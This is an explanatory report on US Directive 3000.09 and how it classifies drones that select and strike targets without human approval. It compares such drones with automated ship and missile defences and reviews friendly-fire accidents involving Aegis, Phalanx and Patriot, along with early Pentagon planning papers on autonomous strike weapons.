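# US policy on drones that strike without human approval, and how it differs from automated self-defence

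## What does it mean for a drone to decide on a lethal strike?

Armed drones are uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles or boats that carry weapons. A person usually steers them over a radio link and chooses what they attack. Software can do some or all of this work. Armed forces want this because an enemy can jam the link and one operator cannot handle a hundred drones at once. Critics fear that such weapons will kill people whom nobody chose to attack.

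The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, also called the Department of War since September 2025) sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09. The directive dates from 2012, and its latest known version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). US policy does not prohibit weapons that pick targets by themselves, contrary to a number of news reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress. The directive also gives lighter treatment to certain automatic defences, such as those that ships and bases use to shoot down incoming missiles. Readers need to know what official texts mean by a few ordinary words, especially "select", to tell whether US planners have provided for drones that strike without human approval and how the policy separates such drones from those defences.

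### The steps of an attack

Soldiers call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain. They divide it in various ways, but six steps are enough to describe a drone strike. A person or machine must find an object, identify it (for example, as an enemy tank), select it as the target, approve the attack, fire, and guide the weapon to impact. A loitering munition is an expendable drone that circles an area and destroys itself when it hits its target. For this kind of drone, firing means starting the final dive.

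Software may carry out most steps of a strike while a human still decides. In a weapon that the Department of Defense classes as semi-autonomous, software may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to an operator, rank the targets already selected, time the shot, and home in on the target at the end of the flight, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets. A drone's software may therefore find a tank, identify it, choose when to fire and steer the warhead, and the weapon is still semi-autonomous as long as a person selected that tank.

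The directive's definitions do not treat approval as a separate step. If software marks a vehicle on a screen and the operator presses a button to consent, the operator has selected the target under the directive. The definition does not specify how long the operator must look or how much the operator must know before consenting.

Ross Coffman, a retired US Army lieutenant general, told Schogol, a reporter at the news site Task & Purpose, that US adversaries are developing a weapon with an AI-equipped sensor that detects movement and then fires automatically. No person selects the target in that case. The Congressional Research Service notes that the directive classifies weapons mainly by the operator's role, not by how advanced the technology is, so such a weapon need not be sophisticated. "Deciding" is shorthand here for firing when sensor data meet a condition that people set beforehand.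 A mine works in much the same way, though the Pentagon excludes mines from the directive.

### Autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense directive's glossary defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, after someone has activated it, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Engaging a target means using force against it. The 2012 version said "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it at the time, and some official papers still use that wording. Dropping "human" changes little, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

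An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is designed to let operators step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. It is still an autonomous weapon under the directive because it selects and attacks targets without waiting for human approval.

A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is meant to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, including some that lock on to a target only after launch. With those, crews rely on tactics and procedures to make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when the missile's seeker switches on. Because a person selected the target, the missile counts as semi-autonomous even if nobody can stop it after launch.

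Whether a drone is working as an autonomous weapon depends partly on what counts as a specific target group. The Department of Defense describes it as a discrete group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, formation of tanks or flotilla of vessels. A general class or type of target, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. An operator who orders an attack on the column now crossing a certain bridge has therefore selected a target group. If the order is instead to attack any tank of a given model, the operator has not selected a target in the directive's sense, and a drone that carries out the order by itself is working as an autonomous weapon.

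Under the glossary, a weapon is autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets by itself, and semi-autonomous if its makers and users intend it to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can select and engage targets by itself, but whose owners choose not to use that ability, fits both definitions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius 600 and 700 drones, made by the US company Anduril. They can recognise and track targets by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as operator-supervised. Yet the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which makes the Altius semi-autonomous in use. The Pentagon resolves part of this overlap by treating a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous when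 deciding whether it needs senior review, the approval by three top officials that most autonomous weapons require.

### The loop, and the difference between flying and targeting

Journalists, academics and many officials use different terms, based on the human's role. A human "in the loop" must approve each attack, a human "on the loop" watches and can stop it, and a human "out of the loop" can do neither. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons respectively.

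The loop terms match the directive's categories only roughly, and the directive does not use them. For example, an operator may select a formation of ten tanks once, and a group of drones may then carry out ten attacks. The Pentagon would call those drones semi-autonomous, but someone who takes "in the loop" to mean approving every shot separately would say the human left the loop after giving the order.

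The word "autonomous" can also confuse because engineers apply it to flight. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, separates the jobs for which most drones now need a link to an operator: flying, navigating, identifying targets and pulling the trigger. Software can take over flying and navigating while a person still chooses the target. A drone that takes off, plots a route without satellite navigation and lands again is autonomous in the engineer's sense, but if it carries no weapon, the directive does not apply to it. Conversely, a pilot might steer an armed drone by hand to the edge of a battlefield and then hand over to software that picks the targets. That drone is an autonomous weapon even if it did little of the flying by itself.

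Just Security reports that in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators selected the final target groups on their screens. It says the drones could adjust their flight path after losing the radio signal, rank targets by computer vision and detonate on impact. Even with this much automation, the drones fit the semi-autonomous category.

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a drone or a person chose the target. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council said that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone, was used in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link between operator and weapon. Some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes this, and the lack of a data link does not prove full autonomy, since a drone can lose contact after a person has chosen its target. Specialists also use "autonomous" loosely.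 A CSIS paper calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous" but also states that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone. CSIS researchers also want the Pentagon to count software that selects targets as a weapon in its own right.

### One drone against a tank column, in three modes

Suppose a brigade has an armed drone that can recognise tanks, and a column of twelve enemy tanks is moving along a road. The brigade can use the same drone in three ways.

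| How the brigade uses the drone | Who selects the tanks | Who can stop the attack | Category in Directive 3000.09 | Loop term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An operator picks the tanks | The operator | Perhaps nobody, after launch | Semi-autonomous | In the loop |
| The drone picks while an operator watches | Software | The operator | Operator-supervised autonomous | On the loop |
| The drone picks with no link | Software | Nobody | Autonomous, unsupervised | Out of the loop |

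If the operator picks the target, the classification stays the same even if the drone loses its link a minute later and finishes the attack alone. The classification may change, however, if the target moves. Just Security describes a swarm launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance had spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the swarm searches the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether the operator's choice still covers them. The directive has no rule on how cohesive a group must be or how long a selection remains valid. The wider and longer the swarm searches, the harder it is to say that a person selected the tank it hits.

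A drone is operator-supervised only if its operator can end an engagement before the damage occurs. A drone whose operator sees its choice only after impact does not meet that definition, even if its maker calls it operator-supervised. Jamming can also cut the operator's link during a supervised attack, which then continues without supervision unless the drone breaks off when it loses contact.

Even when the drone has no link, a commander has chosen to send it to that road, at that hour, against tanks. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard it does not define further. The Congressional Research Service explains that this requires human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use the weapon, but not manual control of it. The policy therefore does not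 forbid the no-link attack as such. However, no person chose the particular tanks, and that is what "a strike without human approval" means. Both modes in which software picks the tanks would need senior review, because the self-defence exemption covers intercepting an incoming attack, not destroying a column on a road.

### Which official texts bind, and who can change them

Evidence about US intentions comes from documents with very different levels of authority. A concept paper describes forces the military might build and how they might fight. It does not authorize any office to buy or fire a weapon, and the office that wrote it can revise or drop it. A plan for autonomous strike drones in such a paper is good evidence that planners considered them, but not that anyone had permission to build them.

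A directive binds the whole department, from the services that buy weapons to the commanders who use them. The department's leaders can change it, and the President can order them to. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the 2023 version. President Trump ordered an update on 5 June 2026 in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary of War 90 days to issue it and called for a review every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* noted that week. In August the official list, the Department of War's *DoW Directives*, still dated the directive 25 January 2023, and no replacement appears to have come out by early December 2026, which suggests that the 2023 text remains in force.

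Doctrine is the military's standing guidance on how to fight. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, is responsible for the doctrine that all services share, under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025). Each service also writes its own doctrine and keeps it consistent with the joint doctrine. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), for instance, records that the service revised its targeting publication to include changes from the joint one. Doctrine can explain how to use an autonomous weapon, but it cannot exempt the weapon from the directive.

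Rules of engagement are orders on when, and against whom, the military may use force. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing rules, and commanders can tighten them for a particular operation. Under the directive, anyone who operates an autonomous weapon must follow them. So a drone that has passed every review may still go unused in one theatre because the rules there require a person to approve each target.

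A statute outranks all of these, and only Congress can pass or amend one, normally with the President's signature. The statutes the Congressional Research Service lists on Directive 3000.09 concern disclosure. The Secretary must notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive, tell Congress of any waiver issued under it, and report every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. None of these provisions forbids such a weapon. Congress may go further, and in July 2026 Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reported a step in that direction, though the committee's approval did not make the rules law.

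Directive 3000.09 does not require a human operator to always be in the loop, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a news report from June 2026, quotes an unnamed defence official who wrongly said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". An official's remark is not binding.

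### No agreed definition abroad

These categories are American. States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014 but have not agreed on a definition, according to the Congressional Research Service. They also disagree about what role humans should keep. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, compares several official positions. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", while Britain calls for "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. In September 2025 a group of 42 states, not including Australia, also asked for "meaningful human control". Just Security considers that phrase as ambiguous as the Pentagon's own standard, and says the dispute over definitions is one of the main reasons the UN talks have missed their goals.

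## How do automated self-defence weapons work, and how have they failed?

For decades US forces have used defences that can fire without a person approving each shot, and Directive 3000.09 exempts some of them from senior review. Three such defences have long public records. Phalanx is a gun that protects one ship at close range. Aegis links the radar, computers and missiles of US cruisers and destroyers. Patriot is an Army missile battery that defends places on land. Each follows much the same steps as a strike drone, from finding an object to guiding the shot, and the crew decides beforehand how many of those steps the computer may take alone.

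### From detection to firing

Phalanx fires 20-millimetre shells at missiles and aircraft that have got past a ship's other defences. Its radar finds an object, and its computer checks whether the object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it could hit the ship. The computer does not work out whether the object is a missile or an airliner. The system then automatically tracks the target, fires and assesses whether it has destroyed it, according to the U.S. Navy fact sheet *MK 15* (2021). *Close-In Weapons Subsystem*, a Navy training text, explains that the crew can choose between automatic and manual modes against aircraft and missiles, and can control the gun from a panel beside it or a remote one. Against boats and helicopters, the later Block 1B version keeps a person in the loop.

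An Aegis ship's radar also detects objects automatically. It can follow more than 100 at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The computer keeps a running record, called a track, of each object's position, course and speed. Sailors in the combat information centre, the room from which the crew directs the fighting, help decide whether a track is friendly, hostile or unknown.

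The crew can also enter rules for how the ship reacts to particular threats. The Navy calls these rules "doctrine" in *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for ship manuals. Here the word means computer settings, not the written guidance that commanders follow. The Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships* explained in 1991 that the crew can let the computers control the weapons automatically. Otherwise a person releases the missiles. Officers can also order a ship to break off an engagement, hold fire or cease fire.

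A Patriot battery's computers classify the objects its radar detects, tell types of missile apart and predict where the missiles will land. MIT Technology Review reported that operators see the results as icons on a screen. The battery also sends out a coded radio query, known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which friendly aircraft answer automatically. A missing reply does not prove that an aircraft is hostile, because the equipment at either end may be broken.

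Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode does not fire until an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. An operator can also abort the interceptor in flight. Under the directive, Patriot in automatic mode is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, with the crew on the loop.

Hawley, an Army psychologist who has studied Patriot since the late 1970s, considers its automatic mode close to all-or-nothing, with few points where operators can influence an engagement. Engineers adapted the mode's logic from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at much lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft fly and misidentification is far more likely.

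### How much time a crew has

Crews use automatic firing because they may have very little time. A ship's radar cannot see a missile that is still below the horizon. With heights in metres, and allowing for the way the atmosphere bends radar waves, the greatest distance in kilometres at which a radar can see a target is about:

4.12 × (√radar height + √target height)

For a radar 20 m above the sea and a missile flying at 5 m, the radar horizon is 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 27.6 km. A missile covers that distance in 92 seconds at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, and in 31 seconds at 900 m/s.

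If one operator needs ten seconds to examine each missile and approve a shot, the operator can deal with nine of the slow missiles or three of the fast ones. If the enemy sends ten slow missiles together, the last arrives before the operator gets to it. Soldiers call an attack a saturation attack when it has more weapons than operators can handle one by one. A taller mast helps only a little. With the radar at 40 m, it detects the missile from about 35 km, which gives the operator time for two more slow missiles but no more fast ones.

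These figures overstate the time available, because the interceptor also needs time to launch and fly. When the cruiser USS Vincennes fired in 1988, its missiles launched about 17 seconds after the captain turned the firing key and hit about 21 seconds later. The total of about 38 seconds is longer than the fast missile's entire approach.

Phalanx has even less time because its effective range is about 1.5 km, according to Military Wiki's *Phalanx CIWS*. The slow missile crosses that distance in five seconds and the fast one in less than two. At 75 rounds a second, the gun can fire about 370 rounds at the first and 120 at the second. Both intervals are too short for a ten-second decision, so the crew mainly decides whether to put the gun in automatic mode before the missile gets close.

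Patriot crews may have minutes to respond to a ballistic missile. Iraq's Al Samoud missile flew for three to four minutes and its Al Hussein for six to seven, according to class slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). The crew has only part of that time, since the radar must first find the missile. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for a person to control each step, which is why the Army turned to the automatic mode for them.

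The operator of a drone hunting a ground target can have much longer to decide than a ship's crew under attack. If the drone can circle for two hours, a commander and a lawyer have time to discuss the strike at length, as long as the radio link works and the target stays in view. If the target is a missile launcher about to drive into a tunnel, the operator may have only seconds. But the operator can usually let a doubtful target go, whereas a ship's crew that waits too long may die.

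### The main accidents

| Date | Weapon | What it hit | Deaths | How it came to fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | Missiles from USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser | Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner | 290 | The captain turned the firing key |
| 25 February 1991 | Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett | The battleship USS Missouri | None recorded | Allegedly at decoys, which suggests automatic mode |
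| 22–23 March 2003 | Patriot | A British Tornado jet | 2 | Under a largely automatic procedure |
| 2 April 2003 | Patriot | A US Navy F/A-18 jet | 1 | In automatic mode |
| 22 December 2024 | Missiles from USS Gettysburg, an Aegis cruiser | A US Navy F/A-18 jet | None | The captain decided to fire |

In some of these cases, the machine misclassified an object. In others, people misread correct data or trusted equipment they should have questioned. Most of the inquiries found more than one cause.

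### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

In 1988, US crews in the Persian Gulf had a recent reason to fear firing too late. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles had hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, the crew had put the ship's Phalanx in standby mode about a minute before the first missile struck. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement and stressed that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first.

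The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes. The radar detected the plane immediately, 47 nautical miles away. About three minutes later, crew members heard a report that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. The ship sent repeated radio warnings and received no answer. The captain had planned to fire when the plane was 20 nautical miles away, but he held off for about two more minutes before turning the firing key. The missiles hit the airliner eight nautical miles from the ship.

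Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. The plane was climbing inside a civilian air corridor and transmitting the code the airport had assigned it. But a sailor announced several times that it was descending and speeding up. The officer who advised the captain on air threats passed this on without checking the readout in front of him, which would have shown the plane climbing. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Medical experts suggested that the sailor expected an attack and that his mind may have rejected data that did not fit that expectation.

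The F-14 label came from a separate mistake. The operator who checked the plane's IFF signal had to set by hand the distance from which the equipment picked up signals, and left it set to the airport while the plane flew away. The equipment may have picked up a signal from a military aircraft at the airport. Aegis had not classified the airliner as a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised the system as able to identify types of aircraft.

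The main failure was therefore human. The officers believed their colleagues over an accurate readout, so the problem was not over-trust in the machine. The equipment's design also contributed, because the large screens that the captain watched could not show altitude in real time and he had to depend on spoken reports.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. Crowe thought it unlikely to have determined the captain's decision, given how little time he had and how much else looked threatening. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, wrote that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe had initially told the public that the plane was diving and outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry contradicted both statements.

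The Navy disciplined nobody, but Crowe recommended displays that separate crucial information from the rest and show whether an aircraft is climbing or descending. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

### Phalanx and USS Missouri

The case of the battleship USS Missouri may be the clearest error by a machine, but the evidence for it is weak. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi forces fired a Silkworm anti-ship missile at the Missouri. The crew released flares and chaff, which is clouds of metallic strips that reflect radar waves. These confused the missile, and the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot it down, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *USS Missouri under Attack by Iraqi Silkworm*.

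WW2DB's *25 Feb 1991*, a page in a history site's timeline, records that Jarrett accidentally damaged Missouri. Military Wiki's *USS Jarrett (FFG-33)*, a volunteer-written page, gives more detail but qualifies it with "allegedly". It says Jarrett's Phalanx fired at the chaff and stray rounds hit the battleship, including one that went through a bulkhead and lodged in a passageway. If that is correct, the gun's computer mistook a cloud of metal for an incoming threat, and no operator chose the target.

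A crew can also point the gun at the wrong object. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer on an exercise with the US Navy shot down an American A-6 aircraft that was towing a practice target. The crew had the plane in their sights instead of the target behind it, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. Both airmen survived.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense. But friendly aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the same month. If the software had misclassified only one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms, compared with nine real missiles.

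In the first accident, the battery's computers classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The Tornado's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was not working, so it did not correct the mistake. The crew was allowed to engage anti-radiation missiles in self-defence. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) noted that both airmen died.

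Commanders then tried to add a human check by ordering batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that the computers could stay in automatic mode without being able to fire. Hawley describes how this arrangement failed on 2 April, when radar interference created a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The officer either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared the supposed missile, it switched on its seeker, detected a US Navy F/A-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

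The machine produced the false track in error, but a person gave the order that led to the launch. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the engagement after launch. Hawley disagreed, arguing that the board judged with hindsight and that the crew had done what the Army trained it to do.

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the war (18%) were against friendly aircraft, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable. In a third incident, a Patriot battery mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response, as Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reported.

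The Defense Science Board found three general weaknesses. The identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Air defence units shared too little information, so a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and operators were "trained to trust the system's software". That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

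Hawley puts more weight on over-trust. In 1992 he warned colleagues that the Army was relying too much on the automatic mode after its success in the 1991 war, but the Army still reduced crews' experience and training. He concludes that when operators lack the skill to question an automated weapon, it is fully automated in practice, even with someone at the controls. Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he predicted the problem, but the Defense Science Board also criticised the training and called for more operator control.

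Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reported that an Army briefing soon after the war recommended operating Patriot manually and making every effort "to avoid autonomous fire units". In air defence, an autonomous unit is usually one cut off from its headquarters, so the phrase concerns isolated crews as well as computers. The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations in the field, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This could protect friendly aircraft, but crews often have no time to ask permission to shoot at a ballistic missile.

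The Army also added checks to the chain of command and taught crews how to question the computer's classifications. But by 2017 it had not lengthened training much, and Hawley still thought it was too short for such a complex job.

### USS Gettysburg in 2024

The cruiser Gettysburg was helping to defend the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. Its crew mistook F/A-18s returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles. One of the cruiser's missiles destroyed a jet after its crew had ejected. A second passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The cruiser also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

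The ship's IFF system, which should have identified the jets as friendly, failed intermittently, and so did Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was down. Some also thought that all friendly aircraft had already landed. A crew that believes its IFF is working is more likely to mistake an aircraft that gives no friendly reply for an enemy. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that the two systems worked.

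Like the Patriot crews in 2003, Gettysburg's crew trusted their equipment too much. The Patriot crews had believed a false warning, while Gettysburg's crew relied on equipment to identify friendly aircraft. Investigators criticised sailors at several levels for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology but blamed the captain most, calling his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025).

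Investigators cited "multiple data points" available to the crew that indicated the jets were friendly, The Washington Times (2025) reported. They also concluded that sailors across the carrier group had enough information and time to prevent the accident, according to Task & Purpose. The carrier group's watch officer gave no order to stop firing for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. A lack of time therefore does not explain the accident, although the Houthi attack that night had put the crew under pressure.

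U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and the failure of the cruiser's sailors to challenge mistakes forcefully. Gettysburg had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The summary does not mention the faulty equipment, but a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem affected more than cruisers, and The War Zone reports that the Navy has since spent over $55 million on fixing Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives and replaced the captain in early 2025.

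### Incidents in 2026

Several friendly-fire incidents during the war between the United States and Iran do not clearly involve automated defences. On 2 March 2026 local time, three US F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. The first official account, U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which could suggest a missile battery. But people familiar with the case suspected at least one piloted Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. "Incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft led an F-16 pilot to eject on 4 December, according to Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026).

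A Patriot missile was involved in an explosion in Bahrain on 9 March that damaged homes and, by the government's count, injured 32 people, including children. US and Bahraini officials at first blamed an Iranian drone. Landay, Pell and Hartman (2026) reported in *Patriot missile involved in Bahrain blast likely US-operated, analysis finds* that Bahrain acknowledged the Patriot's involvement only after questions from Reuters. According to Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, officials maintained that the missile had hit a drone above the neighbourhood and that both had exploded in the air.

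Independent researchers doubt that explanation. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) concluded with "moderate-to-high confidence" that a US-operated interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood, and they noted the absence of debris from an Iranian drone. Their evidence concerns the interceptor's path and the damage, and does not establish whether the battery was in automatic mode, its software had misclassified anything, or an operator had approved the shot.

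## Did US planners propose drones that strike without a human decision?

US planners proposed drones that could strike without a human decision, but only in planning papers that did not authorise anyone to build or use them. In 2003 a small military study group described robots that would fight largely by themselves. In 2009 the Air Force's two most senior leaders signed a plan that placed "automatic target engagement" somewhere between fiscal years 2025 and 2047, on condition that political and military leaders first resolved the legal and ethical questions. Pentagon-wide roadmaps from the same years left the decision to fire with a person, at least for a long time.

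### Two weapons that searched for their own targets

US forces had come close to using drones that strike without a human decision before planners wrote much about the idea. In the 1980s the Navy fielded an anti-ship version of its Tomahawk cruise missile with a range of about 450 km, far beyond the reach of the launching ship's radar. At roughly 880 km/h, the missile took half an hour to fly that far, and by then a target moving at 30 knots could be 28 km from its last known position. The missile therefore flew a search pattern over the area and attacked a ship that its own radar found.

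The crew launched the missile at a particular ship or formation, which would make it semi-autonomous under today's directive. But the missile might have hit a merchant ship if one had been the first vessel in the search area, and the crew could not call the missile back. The Navy withdrew this version in the 1990s, apparently without ever firing it in combat.

The Air Force and Lockheed Martin went further with the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS), a small jet-powered munition designed to fly over an area and scan the ground with a laser. Its software would compare the shapes it detected with stored models of targets, such as missile launchers, and attack when it found a match. People would have chosen the area and the types of target, but not the particular vehicle, so LOCAAS in this mode would have been an autonomous weapon under the directive. The Air Force cancelled it in the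 2000s before any unit received it.

Both were single-use munitions. Mike Leahy, an Air Force colonel, ran a demonstration of reusable combat drones at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He said that in his programme, by contrast, there would always be a human battle manager in the loop to select and attack targets, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Experts*.

### The Joint Forces Command study of 2003

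In 2003, US Joint Forces Command, a headquarters that developed ways for the services to fight together, produced a study called "Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop". It came from the command's Project Alpha, where teams of three or four people examined new ideas. The study suggested that networked autonomous robots might be normal on the battlefield by 2025 (U.S. Joint Forces Command, *Military Robots of the Future*, 2003).

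A librarian at the U.S. Naval War College (2014) identified the study as Report 03-10 but could not find a copy in the Pentagon's technical archive. The best public evidence of its contents comes from the command's summary and AFCEA's *Robotics Concepts Take Shape*, an article based on interviews with the team.

The team called its robots "tactical autonomous combatants", a term that covered supply vehicles and reconnaissance aircraft as well as armed machines. Gordon Johnson, who led the study, told AFCEA that people would give the machines "broad mission statements" and let them work together to carry out the missions. The machines would make decisions within rules of engagement that people had programmed into them.

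One of Johnson's examples left no time for human approval. A machine in a city would detect a gunshot, locate the shooter to within a metre and return fire in a fraction of a second. "Before he can drop that weapon and run, he's probably already dead," Johnson said. Like a ship's defensive gun, the machine would be responding to an attack, but it would fire at a person instead of a missile.

In other statements, Johnson described more human involvement than the study's title suggests. He told U.S. Joint Forces Command that the robots would have "some limited human supervision" and that humans would still need to guide them, which is closer to a human on the loop than out of it. He also set three conditions for using the robots: they had to serve national security at least as well as humans, keep people out of danger and save money.

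Johnson's military argument was that robots would keep advancing under artillery fire, while soldiers take cover and stop to rescue the wounded. Armies generally consider a force unable to fight once it has lost 35% of its strength, but an enemy would have to destroy every robot to stop a robot force. He also argued that autonomy would let a robot finish its mission after the enemy had jammed its communications.

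Russ Richards, Project Alpha's director, expected military culture to be the greatest obstacle. He argued that the armed forces had already accepted something similar to robots that attack, since Patriot batteries and close-in weapons such as Phalanx were "pretty autonomous". The comparison was awkward because Patriot batteries had shot down two friendly jets in Iraq only a few months earlier. It was also incomplete, because Patriot and Phalanx fire at things that approach what they are protecting, while a robot sent out with a broad mission would search for enemies among whatever else was there.

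The team wanted the Pentagon to set up an office to coordinate the services' separate robot programmes. Johnson acknowledged that the department had no shared vision for such machines, and the report still had to go up the command's own chain. The study is good evidence that military staff argued for largely autonomous weapons in 2003, but not that the department agreed with them.

### The Pentagon's roadmaps, 2005 to 2009

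The Pentagon published a series of roadmaps for uncrewed aircraft and, later, for ground vehicles and vessels. The 2005 edition acknowledged that officials were reluctant to "cede weapons release authority to a machine", in the words of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will We Have an Unmanned Armada?*. The magazine listed this reluctance among the barriers to achieving the roadmap's vision, along with the difficulty of getting permission to fly drones in civilian airspace. If that summary is fair, the planners saw human approval partly as an obstacle to overcome.

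The Department of Defense's *Unmanned Systems Roadmap 2007-2032* (2007) called arming uncrewed systems "highly controversial" and recommended a patient "crawl-walk-run" approach. It said the first armed systems might need a person in the loop, as the Predator drone did. The military might consider "more autonomous operations with weapons" as confidence in the systems' reliability and targeting software grew.

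Two other passages in the same chapter differ on the role of humans, and nobody reconciled them. In one, officials listed authorising the use of weapons among the jobs that humans must do even in highly autonomous systems. In the other, on computer processors, they described "the ultimate goal" as replacing operators with machines that equalled or surpassed them in thinking speed and memory. Planners also thought the technology was far off, and expected it to be at least another decade before machines could recognise targets by sight in natural conditions.

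This roadmap came from the top of the department and was meant to guide spending on research and equipment. Gilmore (2007), in *Report Reflects Future for Military's Unmanned Systems*, reported that Dyke Weatherington, an official in the Pentagon's acquisition office, presented it to journalists that December. Even so, the phrase "may be considered" leaves the question of autonomous attack for someone else to decide later.

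The next edition, the Department of Defense's *FY2009–2034 Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* (2009), was clearer. It stated that a human operator would keep full control of the decision to pull the trigger or launch a missile "for a significant period into the future". Software would carry out many other steps in the firing sequence, but the decision to fire would probably not become fully automatic until officials had resolved concerns about law, rules of engagement and safety.

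The planners did not give a number of years, although the roadmap ran to 2034, and they did not permanently rule out automatic firing. They expected drones to take on more violent work in the meantime, including air-to-air combat, attacks on air defences and, for ground vehicles, crowd control ranging from non-lethal to lethal.

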